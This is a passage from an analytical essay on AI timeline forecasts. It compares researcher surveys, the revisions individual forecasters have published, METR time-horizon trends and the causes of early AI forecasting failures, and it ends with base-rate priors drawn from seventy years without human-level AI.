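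Some individual predictions differed greatly from the average. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%, achieving less than a fifth of the predicted gain. It also predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. But it underestimated revenue, predicting an annualised $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Weighting each category equally gives a pace of 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

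AI 2027 used the year its writers considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median of the new one, and so reported a larger delay than there had been. A right-skewed distribution has a median later than its most likely year, so this comparison would suggest overoptimism even if the forecast had not changed.

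### Whether the arrival date still recedes

Arrival forecasts that have not expired can still be tested for one fault. If human-level AI is always twenty years away, the forecast date moves one year later with each year that passes. Let $M$ be the median arrival date and $I$ the predicted interval, so that $I = M - t$ in year $t$. Between two surveys,

$$\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta M}{\Delta t} - 1$$

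If forecasters move their predicted date one year later each year, the interval until that date stays the same. If they keep the same date, the interval shrinks by one year per year. If it shrinks faster than that, they are moving the date earlier.

The best data come from the three researcher surveys that used the same definition of HLMI:

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Predicted interval | Median if the interval had stayed at 45 years |
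|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2068 |

(An early report, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), gave the second survey's median as 2059, 37 years away.) From 2016 to 2022, the interval between the survey and the median forecast date shrank by 1.2 years per year, so the researchers were roughly keeping to a fixed date. It then shrank by 14 years between 2022 and 2023. Over the whole period it shrank by three years per year, and the 2023 median was 21 years earlier than it would have been if the interval had stayed at its 2016 length.

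A forecaster who learns only that human-level AI has not arrived yet has no reason to predict an earlier date. If the hazard rate is constant, for example, the expected wait stays the same, so the expected date moves later. The researchers must have moved their forecasts earlier because of something they saw, and ChatGPT came out between the second survey and the third.

Some of the drop may come from changes in the survey. The 2023 round invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants, so the two groups may have differed. The median also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, and how they then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The choice of method could move the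 medians by years, but a method applied the same way to every round is unlikely to create a 21-year drop.

### Is 2047 just another "twenty years away"?

The 2047 median, however, was only 21 years away in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues still cited it as the latest large-survey estimate. Armstrong and Sotala found that older predictions were commonly 15 to 25 years away, so a sceptic could say that the surveyed researchers have simply given the traditional answer.

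But if respondents had habitually said "twenty years", their answers in the earlier surveys would have been very different. They would have said about 2036 instead of 2061 in 2016, and about 2042 instead of 2060 in 2022. Their actual forecasts were 45 and 38 years away, both far outside the range of 15 to 25 years. A forecaster who never changes their date will also fall within that range eventually. From 2022 until 2032, for example, someone who always predicts 2047 will be predicting AI in 15 to 25 years.

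The researchers' date may have moved earlier until it was about twenty years away, and may now start to move later. A single median can't rule this out, but the next few will help. If researchers surveyed in 2030 still say 2047, the date will be 17 years away, but if they say 2054, it will be 24 years away again.

The LEAP results from 2026 give the sceptic some support. The panel's experts had a median of 2050 for AGI, or 24 years away, the same interval researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The superforecasters' median was 2047, or 21 years away. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' median is about 2057, or 31 years away. Compared with the researcher surveys, these results seem to show that the predicted date has begun to move later.

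That comparison mixes different people and different events. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work and requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI's, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. However, LEAP's dates are for when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A panel can take years to agree on that, so the late dates may partly reflect slow recognition.

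LEAP asked the same people another question twice, which makes it a better test. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how much AI would have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. If their expected dates for powerful AI had moved later over those nine months, AI would have had less time to affect society before 2040, and their estimates would have fallen. Instead, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, though these rises are small and most people hardly changed their answers.

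Other forecasts no longer fall in the twenty-year range. The Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system is April 2030, now less than four years away. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. They treat a shift in the same direction across several independent methods as a stronger signal than a shift in any one. But the methods are only partly independent, because the people who use them read each other's work and saw the same AI models released.

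### Two forecasters who published their changes of mind

An individual's record shows how one person reacted to events, whereas surveys recruit different people each time. The AI Futures Project published the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo had given since 2018. The first two are inferences from his answers to other questions, such as a 30% chance by 2040. The November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Where he named only a year, the intervals below end in the middle of that year.

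| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Predicted interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 52 years |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 years |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years |

The time left until Kokotajlo's predicted date shrank sharply between 2018 and 2020. From the end of 2022 until January 2025 he kept to 2027, so the time left shrank by a year per year. During 2025 he moved the date three and a half years later, whereas a forecast that is "always twenty years away" moves only one year later per year. A critic who looked only at 2025 would have seen a typical failing forecast.

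In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The midpoint of that range, 50%, would put the median at the start of 2028, about a year away.

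The November change depended heavily on METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. The same calculation would then put AI's effect at $1.3^{0.8}$, or about 1.2 times, which would hardly justify moving the forecast.

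If METR's central estimate is right, the group's distributions in August were much too narrow, and widening them would have helped more than moving the dates earlier or later. The group's methods also disagree by more than a year. Its full model, when fitted to METR's estimate, puts the arrival of AI good enough to replace the best human research team in February 2027, while the slowest of its simple extrapolations puts it in mid-2028.

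Lifland's record is particularly relevant to forecasters who plan to correct for past overoptimism, because he made that correction. In 2021 his median was about 2060, partly because he suspected that people interested in AI and its safety were biased or selected towards short timelines. A year later it was about 2050, "though still with a fat right tail". It was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025. Over the same period Kokotajlo, whose 2021 date Lifland's correction would have discounted, moved only from 2029 to 2028.

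AGI has not arrived by their definition, so it could still come late enough to justify Lifland's original caution. But by his own later opinion, he had overcorrected by almost thirty years. That opinion may be biased too, since he attributed his mid-2024 move to 2035 at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". During 2025 he moved from 2031 back to 2035, after corrections to his group's model and evidence that AI was speeding up programmers less than he had thought.

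Expectations of an early date have spread since the summer. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If they are wrong, they will find out much sooner than Simon's generation did.

### The much later dates for full automation

The same researchers who brought their HLMI date forward gave quite different answers about the full automation of labour. In 2016 their median date was about 120 years away. By 2022 it had moved nearly thirty years later, to 2164, which was 142 years away. In 2023 it was 2116, or 93 years away.

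A test that used only the first two surveys would have found the median arrival date moving later by more than four years per calendar year, while one that used only the last two would have found it moving rapidly earlier. These swings suggest that few respondents have a settled view about the twenty-second century, and that a change of a few decades in the median means very little. Even so, respondents in every round placed most of the probability far in the future, and all three intervals are outside the range of 15 to 25 years.

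The lower ends of the 2023 forecasts are more informative. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which puts the median about six times as far away as the 10% date. For full automation the dates were 2037 and 2116, a ratio of about 6.6. With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ the ratio would be

$$\frac{\ln 2/\lambda}{-\ln 0.9/\lambda} \approx 6.6$$

The first half of each distribution is therefore close to exponential, with a yearly chance of about 3% for HLMI and 0.7% for full automation. These two points do not show whether the right tail is fat, because a curve can be exponential up to its median and then fall much more slowly.

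### What milestone errors imply for arrival dates

If researchers were 28 years too late about a great mathematical problem, it is tempting to bring their arrival forecast forward by a similar amount. The trouble is that human-level AI, on a strict definition, needs every task on a list, so it arrives with the slowest one:

$$T_{\text{arrival}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to run a company in 2045, solve a great mathematical problem in 2054 and wire any house in 2060. The arrival date is the latest of these dates, 2060. If AI instead solves the problem in 2026, 28 years earlier than forecast, the arrival date doesn't change. If the forecaster had expected the wiring in 2047, the same error would move the arrival date forward by seven years, from 2054 to 2047.

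HLMI includes mathematics, so it cannot arrive before AI can solve such problems. The researchers' answers do not fit this logic well, because the median date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was seven years earlier than the median date for the mathematical problem in the survey a year later. The two surveys had different respondents, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent, but it would be unwise to assume that either date was derived from the other.

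The milestone errors matter more if they have a common cause. Forecasters who were wrong about mathematics because AI in general was improving faster than they realised should move their dates forward for every task, including the wiring, but if they were wrong because proofs are unusually easy to check, they should do so only for tasks whose results are also easy to check. The results so far give some support to the second explanation. The largest surprises came in mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can mark the answers, while forecasts about employment and economic output were about right. SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample, since its answers are also easy to check but forecasters overestimated progress on it.

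Milestone forecasts are also a selected sample. They cover questions that someone can state precisely and score, and researchers then compete to improve the score. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Work that is hard to specify, such as managing a team or caring for a patient, rarely appears on a benchmark, so there is little record of whether forecasters have been too early or too late about it. The underestimates since 2025 are a good reason to consider earlier dates when forecasting research and programming. They are much weaker evidence about HLMI or the full automation of labour, where the slowest tasks may well be physical.

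## Judging whether the causes of the early failures still operate

Simon and Minsky predicted human-level AI decades too early, but since 2025 most forecasters have expected milestones toward it later than they arrived. The early errors are a reason to discount a current forecast only if their causes still operate. People who have studied the early forecasts blame a lack of feedback, mistaking success on one task for general ability, weak computers, the need for new ideas whose arrival nobody could predict, and rewards for predicting exciting dates.

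### Forecasting without feedback

The psychologists James Shanteau, in 1992, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in 2009, studied when experts have good judgement. The answer depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and Sotala used a list of task properties from this research to assess AI forecasts. The table gives their list and applies it to arrival forecasts today. ("Stimuli" are whatever the expert has to assess.)

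| Experts judge well | Experts judge badly | Arrival forecasts in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Changing: new models come out every few months |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Both |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | They disagree even about whether AGI exists |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Some trends are regular, but arrival is not |
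| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Some expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Arrival happens once |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Available for milestones only |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Partly objective |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Partly decomposable |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | A few models exist |

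In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala saw only one clear advantage for AI forecasters, which was that everyone expected them to make errors. They thought feedback mattered most, because experts do far worse without it. Simon had to wait until 1980 to learn that his 1960 forecast had failed, and nobody can improve by practice with feedback that slow. Forecasters could have made up for this by breaking the problem into parts and testing interim predictions. Some did, including Waltz and Kurzweil, but Good's 1978 date was only a guess.

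Milestone forecasters now get results within months, but this helps only if they learn from the results, which Kurzweil did not do very well. In 1999 he published a book of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order, allowing two extra years. The volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true in 42% of their 531 assessments, which the researchers thought impressive for such specific predictions. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

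Direct experience of AI can also mislead people. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Skill at short forecasts may also not carry over to long ones. Sarma and colleagues note that no evidence shows whether opinions on AGI should count for more when they come from AI researchers, who know the field, or from superforecasters, who know how to forecast. In one tournament the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

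Forecasters therefore mostly now get feedback on their milestone forecasts, but they still lack it on their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Lack of feedback makes errors larger without determining their direction, so on its own it is a reason for widening the forecast distribution rather than shifting it.

### Mistaking one success for general ability

Many early researchers took each working program as a step towards a general machine. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled the field's faith that whoever understood great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". They wrote that, in hindsight, somebody should have noticed that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

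The researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester proposed the Dartmouth conference, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and thought it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do, so nobody had a strong reason to think that understanding ordinary English, which any child can do, would be much harder. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa, a pattern later named Moravec's paradox.

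The 1982 Fortune article called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". A combinatorial explosion, in which each further decision multiplies the possibilities, usually stopped the second step. A program that considers 30 options at every step has 900 sequences to examine two steps ahead and about 656 billion eight steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only two steps further.

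The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw much of this in 1965, in a report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI research had repeatedly gone from early success and grand claims to unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He argued that human language is ambiguous and depends on context, that people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, and that computers worked quite differently.

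Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had rarely responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

Armstrong and colleagues also admire the report, but think Dreyfus went too far. He wrote that computers might be near the boundary of their abilities, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought that in the long run people would have to consider machines that were not digital. Digital computers later won at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods then in use. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about those methods but wrong to write as if no others would come along.

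It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus was the critic to trust. He had no background in AI, and other critics argued badly. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that a theorem of mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why it did not also rule out human intelligence. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading, and would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

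The first-step fallacy in its original form is much less of a danger now. A single model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, so nobody has to assume that a method that works for chess will also work for language. Forecasters still have to assume that success at work with checkable answers will carry over to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test this assumption. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who uses success in programming to predict a date for all intellectual work therefore still risks a milder form of the fallacy.

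### Computers too weak for the job

The IBM 701, which Rochester designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than a million for each bit. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected human-level AI from such computers was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. In 1955 that assumption was unproven, though not obviously wrong.

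Shannon understood the problem by 1963. He estimated that the brain had ten billion neurons and that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. He added that nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements even if they had them.

The shortage is much less severe today. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train the leading models has grown four to six times a year since 2010. Over fifteen years, that is a factor of between one billion and 470 billion. Estimates of the brain's computing power still differ by orders of magnitude, but such errors now cost less time. A thousandfold underestimate cost about fifteen years when computing power doubled every eighteen months. If it grows $g$ times a year, the delay is

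$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}$$

years, which is five years for $g = 4$ and just under four for $g = 6$.

Growth this fast requires companies to keep spending more. If their budgets stopped growing and only the hardware improved, a thousandfold error could again cause a fifteen-year delay. Enough hardware also doesn't guarantee a program to run on it, as Turing's prediction showed. Even so, while weak computers are a good explanation of why Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed, they are a poor reason to expect current forecasts to fail in the same way.

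### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress that comes reliably from work and money, and "insight", which is progress that has to wait for a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video game publishers often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom by a ridiculous margin, even though making games is creative work. Managers also estimate the length of projects well if they aren't directly involved, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts from people who build AI.

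Nobody can schedule insight in this way. The forecasts based on computing power treated human-level AI as pure grind, often without any argument that it needed no new ideas. If it does need them, the delay depends on how they combine. Suppose there are three missing ideas, each with a constant chance of being found in any year and an average wait of thirty years. If any one of them is enough, the average wait for AI is

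$$\frac{30}{3} = 10 \text{ years.}$$

If AI needs all three, the wait is

$$30\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}+1\right) = 55 \text{ years.}$$

A forecaster who doesn't know which case applies should have a wide distribution, even if they know exactly how hard each idea is to find.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of an unpredictable insight. They thought its age hinted that a proof was not close. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 153 years, and a forecaster who expected the remaining wait to be proportional to that age would have put the chance of a proof within fourteen years at $14/167$, or about 8%. AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

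Specialists disagreed about the odds even a year before. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Their disagreement supports the claim that insight is hard to predict, but here the insight came early. Uncertainty about missing ideas should therefore add probability to near dates as well as distant ones.

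The proof also weakens the distinction between grind and insight. If AI systems can find new ideas, and more computing power lets them search for more, then work and money can produce some insight. But Armstrong and Sotala had already noted that the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody knows which insights AI lacks, if any. A machine searching for a proof can check whether it has succeeded, but one searching for a better way to build machines has to run slow and expensive experiments, possibly without a clear target. This cause may well still operate, and it is the main reason to keep a substantial right tail.

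### Credit and money for exciting dates

Someone who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit now and runs little risk of embarrassment later. People who need funding have another reason to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, who then ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding had been hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

Much more money is at stake today. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, cost roughly $500 million over a decade. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) puts 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion to $700 billion, at least 1,300 times as much. Sarma and colleagues see this as a real sign of confidence, because companies lose money if they are wrong. But they warn that the companies spending the most often publish the earliest dates, so the spending and the forecasts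 are not independent evidence. A company may also invest without expecting AGI soon, because it fears a competitor will get there first.

Forecast dates have become easier to check. In January 2026 Amodei predicted AI that performs like a Nobel laureate in several fields within one or two years, so he will be in the same job when the deadline passes. That should discourage exaggeration, but forecasters don't seem to suffer much when they are wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that after Musk's forecast for 2025 failed, he made a similar one, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast, and Musk did not reply to either offer.

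Forecasts can also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which began as an observation and became a target that the whole industry planned around. An optimistic AI forecast that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars may help to bring about what it predicts, which Simon's could not do on a 1960s research budget. So the incentive to exaggerate is stronger than ever, but the money also speeds up the work. This incentive is a good reason to move a company leader's predicted date later, though it has little bearing on an anonymous survey.

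### Why deep learning might be a break with the past

Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. The argument that it has made the old record irrelevant begins with its steady returns to computing power. In many experiments, the model's error in predicting its data, $L$, has fallen with the computation $C$ used to train it according to a power law:

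$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Every doubling of $C$ multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.05$, each doubling lowers the error by about 3.4%. Sarma and colleagues report that this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude.

Chess programs also got steadily better on faster computers, but they could still only play chess. Now, for the first time, one training method improves performance across many subjects at once. It is still unclear how lower prediction error translates into general ability.

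METR's time horizons measure ability more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version based on a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had instead reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though models remain weaker at those.

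The trend holds up well when reanalysed to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling every 3.6 months, however, an error of that size would shift the trend by only about four months. It would be more serious if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time itself. The reanalysis could not test for this.

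The third part of the argument is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Good predicted this in 1959, but no early forecaster could measure it. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If both are right, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is rising, and forecasts based on decades when only people did the research will put its arrival too late.

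Sarma and colleagues caution that ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case AI could do a growing share of the research just to keep progress at its old pace. METR's estimate counts against this because it is about the speed of progress, not AI's share of the work. But the estimate is uncertain and covers one company over a short period.

### Why the old pattern might continue

Earlier generations also had impressive demonstrations. Danny Hillis recalled that at MIT in the 1970s "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Researchers had invented powerful methods, but the methods did not seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. A sceptic in 2026 can make the same argument about benchmarks, whose problems are small and well defined compared with most jobs.

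There is good evidence that benchmark scores can exaggerate ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, without the knowledge of the mathematicians who contributed. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking but released a substantially different version.

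METR's tests also have weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks covered an important range of lengths, so one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning work, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. METR's November update answers part of this criticism by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Leaked answers cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no earlier proof existed.

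Data from real work support a stronger objection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is only a little over five doublings. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks, and a forecaster should shift the date later by about that much. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which is more worrying. Four months is a short time, but if the slower growth continues, the lag will lengthen every year and a fixed shift won't correct it.

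Other sceptics think deep learning will need a new paradigm, or at least major additions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop deep learning, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He favours systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world rather than by predicting the next piece of text. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and added that the distribution "has a long tail". His forecast combines a fairly early central date with a substantial right tail.

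A stricter version of this view is that current systems also cannot invent their replacement, because that would take the kind of conceptual leap they can't reliably make. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this, though proving something in an established field is different from creating a new field. Sarma and colleagues also mention a shortage of data. Language models may use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can train on model-generated text, but nobody knows whether it is a full substitute.

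Marcus doubts that deep learning can reach human-level AI by itself, and in September he listed tasks that machines still struggled with, such as avoiding made-up facts and writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. These are fair objections to Musk's claim about everything digital. But sceptics have been wrong too. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics a year before it came true. Earlier scepticism about neural networks also went too far. After Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had certain limits, funding for research on them fell to almost nothing, yet that line of research later produced deep learning.

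Matthews, a former journalist, was himself a sceptic. In 2015 he went to a conference where many people were worried about AI, and wrote an article arguing that they were making a mistake. He assumed that financial institutions, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would have reacted if the danger were real, and he distrusted any argument that took several leaps of imagination. He now thinks both rules of thumb misled him, and gives much more weight to the people he dismissed. As evidence, he cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2026, which turned out to be too low.

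His examples are a selected sample, though, because he would remember the people who have already been proved right. He mentions that the speculation of the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists, went badly wrong. He also works for a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk. His essay is a good reason not to dismiss early dates for sounding strange, but it does not show that they are right.

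The argument that the causes of the early failures no longer operate is strongest for programming, mathematics and some AI research, where the evidence comes from the same kind of work as the forecast. The opposite argument is strongest for work that depends on judgement or physical skill. Neither argument gives much reason to apply the same correction to forecasts for every definition of human-level AI.

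### How accurate other long-range forecasts have been

If forecasts made ten or more years ahead had a known typical error, a forecaster could correct for it without settling any of these arguments. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for one by searching for evaluations of old forecasts and commissioning a new study, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from either.

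Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program counts. Others were precise, but the figures needed to check them no longer existed or were inconsistent. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so a reader can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. There was usually no simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with, so a reader can't tell hard predictions from easy ones. Few studies gave forecasters a clear incentive to be accurate or could show why some did better than others. Muehlhauser was unsure how far the results applied to the forecasts his foundation makes.

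The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but little of it covers long periods. Most forecasts in his best-known project, the source of the term "superforecaster", were for one to six months ahead. An earlier project asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Most of the forecasts he called long-term covered three to five years. The accuracy of these had declined towards chance, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the result. Tetlock and his colleagues published more evidence on the longer forecasts in 2023.

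We therefore don't know whether AI researchers were worse at twenty-year forecasts than other people. Simon's and Minsky's errors may be typical of long-range forecasts about any difficult technology. If so, the record is weaker evidence about AI and stronger evidence about forecasting over decades, and it should count for less against a three-year forecast.

### A checklist for a current forecast

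These questions help the reader judge how closely a particular forecast resembles the early ones. The last column gives the correction that a close resemblance supports.

| Question | Like the early forecasts if | Unlike them if | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone scored this forecaster or method? | Nobody has, or only the forecaster has | Other people have scored several years of predictions | Widening |
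| Does the evidence come from the work the forecast is about? | It comes from tests with checkable answers, but the forecast covers all work | It comes from real work of the same kind | Shift |
| Is there enough computing power? | The date depends on budgets or chips that may never exist | Existing or already funded computers are enough | Shift |
| Does success need an unknown idea? | It probably does, and the forecast allows no time for finding it | Current methods keep improving on tasks that are new to them | Widening, with a fatter right tail |
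| What happens to the forecaster if the date is wrong? | An early date brings money or attention, and an error costs nothing | The forecaster has made a bet or is anonymous | Shift |

A forecast that AI will do most programming by 2029 differs from Simon's on almost every row, unless the forecaster sells the software. A forecast of HLMI by 2029 resembles his much more, because HLMI includes physical work for which there is little evidence and may need ideas that nobody has had. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one missing idea could delay human-level AI by decades even if every other answer were favourable.

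## Calculating what seventy years without human-level AI implies

A forecaster can also ignore what is known about how AI works and reason only from how long researchers have gone without building human-level AI. The field began at Dartmouth in 1956, so by the end of 2026 researchers have spent seventy years on it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and from then on heard only how much work and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI did not yet exist. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less.

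If GPT-6 Astra counts as human-level AI, there is no remaining wait to estimate, but under a stricter definition, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), all seventy years count as years without human-level AI.

### Always expecting twenty more years

Suppose human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and a forecaster in 1956 gives a median of 20 years, or 1976. If it hasn't arrived by then, the same forecaster says 1996, then 2016, then 2036. These forecasts are consistent, because under an exponential distribution the median remaining wait stays 20 years however much time has passed. AI Impacts makes this point about old AI predictions, arguing that a constant predicted interval is some evidence that people are ignoring their surroundings, but weaker evidence than it seems.

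The forecaster may still have chosen the wrong rate. If the median wait is $M$ years, the chance of seventy years without human-level AI is

$$2^{-70/M}$$

This is $2^{-3.5}$, or about 9%, for a median of 20 years and 50% for a median of 70 years. Seventy years without human-level AI therefore favours the slower rate by nearly 6 to 1.

| Median wait | Chance of arrival each year | Chance of no arrival from 1956 to 2026 |
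|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 9% |
| 35 years | 2.0% | 25% |
| 70 years | 1.0% | 50% |
| 200 years | 0.3% | 78% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 95% |

Seventy years without human-level AI is evidence that favours a median of 70 years over one of 10 years by 64 to 1, but favours 1,000 years over 70 by less than 2 to 1. It is therefore strong evidence against the fastest rates, but only weak evidence about whether human-level AI will take a century or a millennium.

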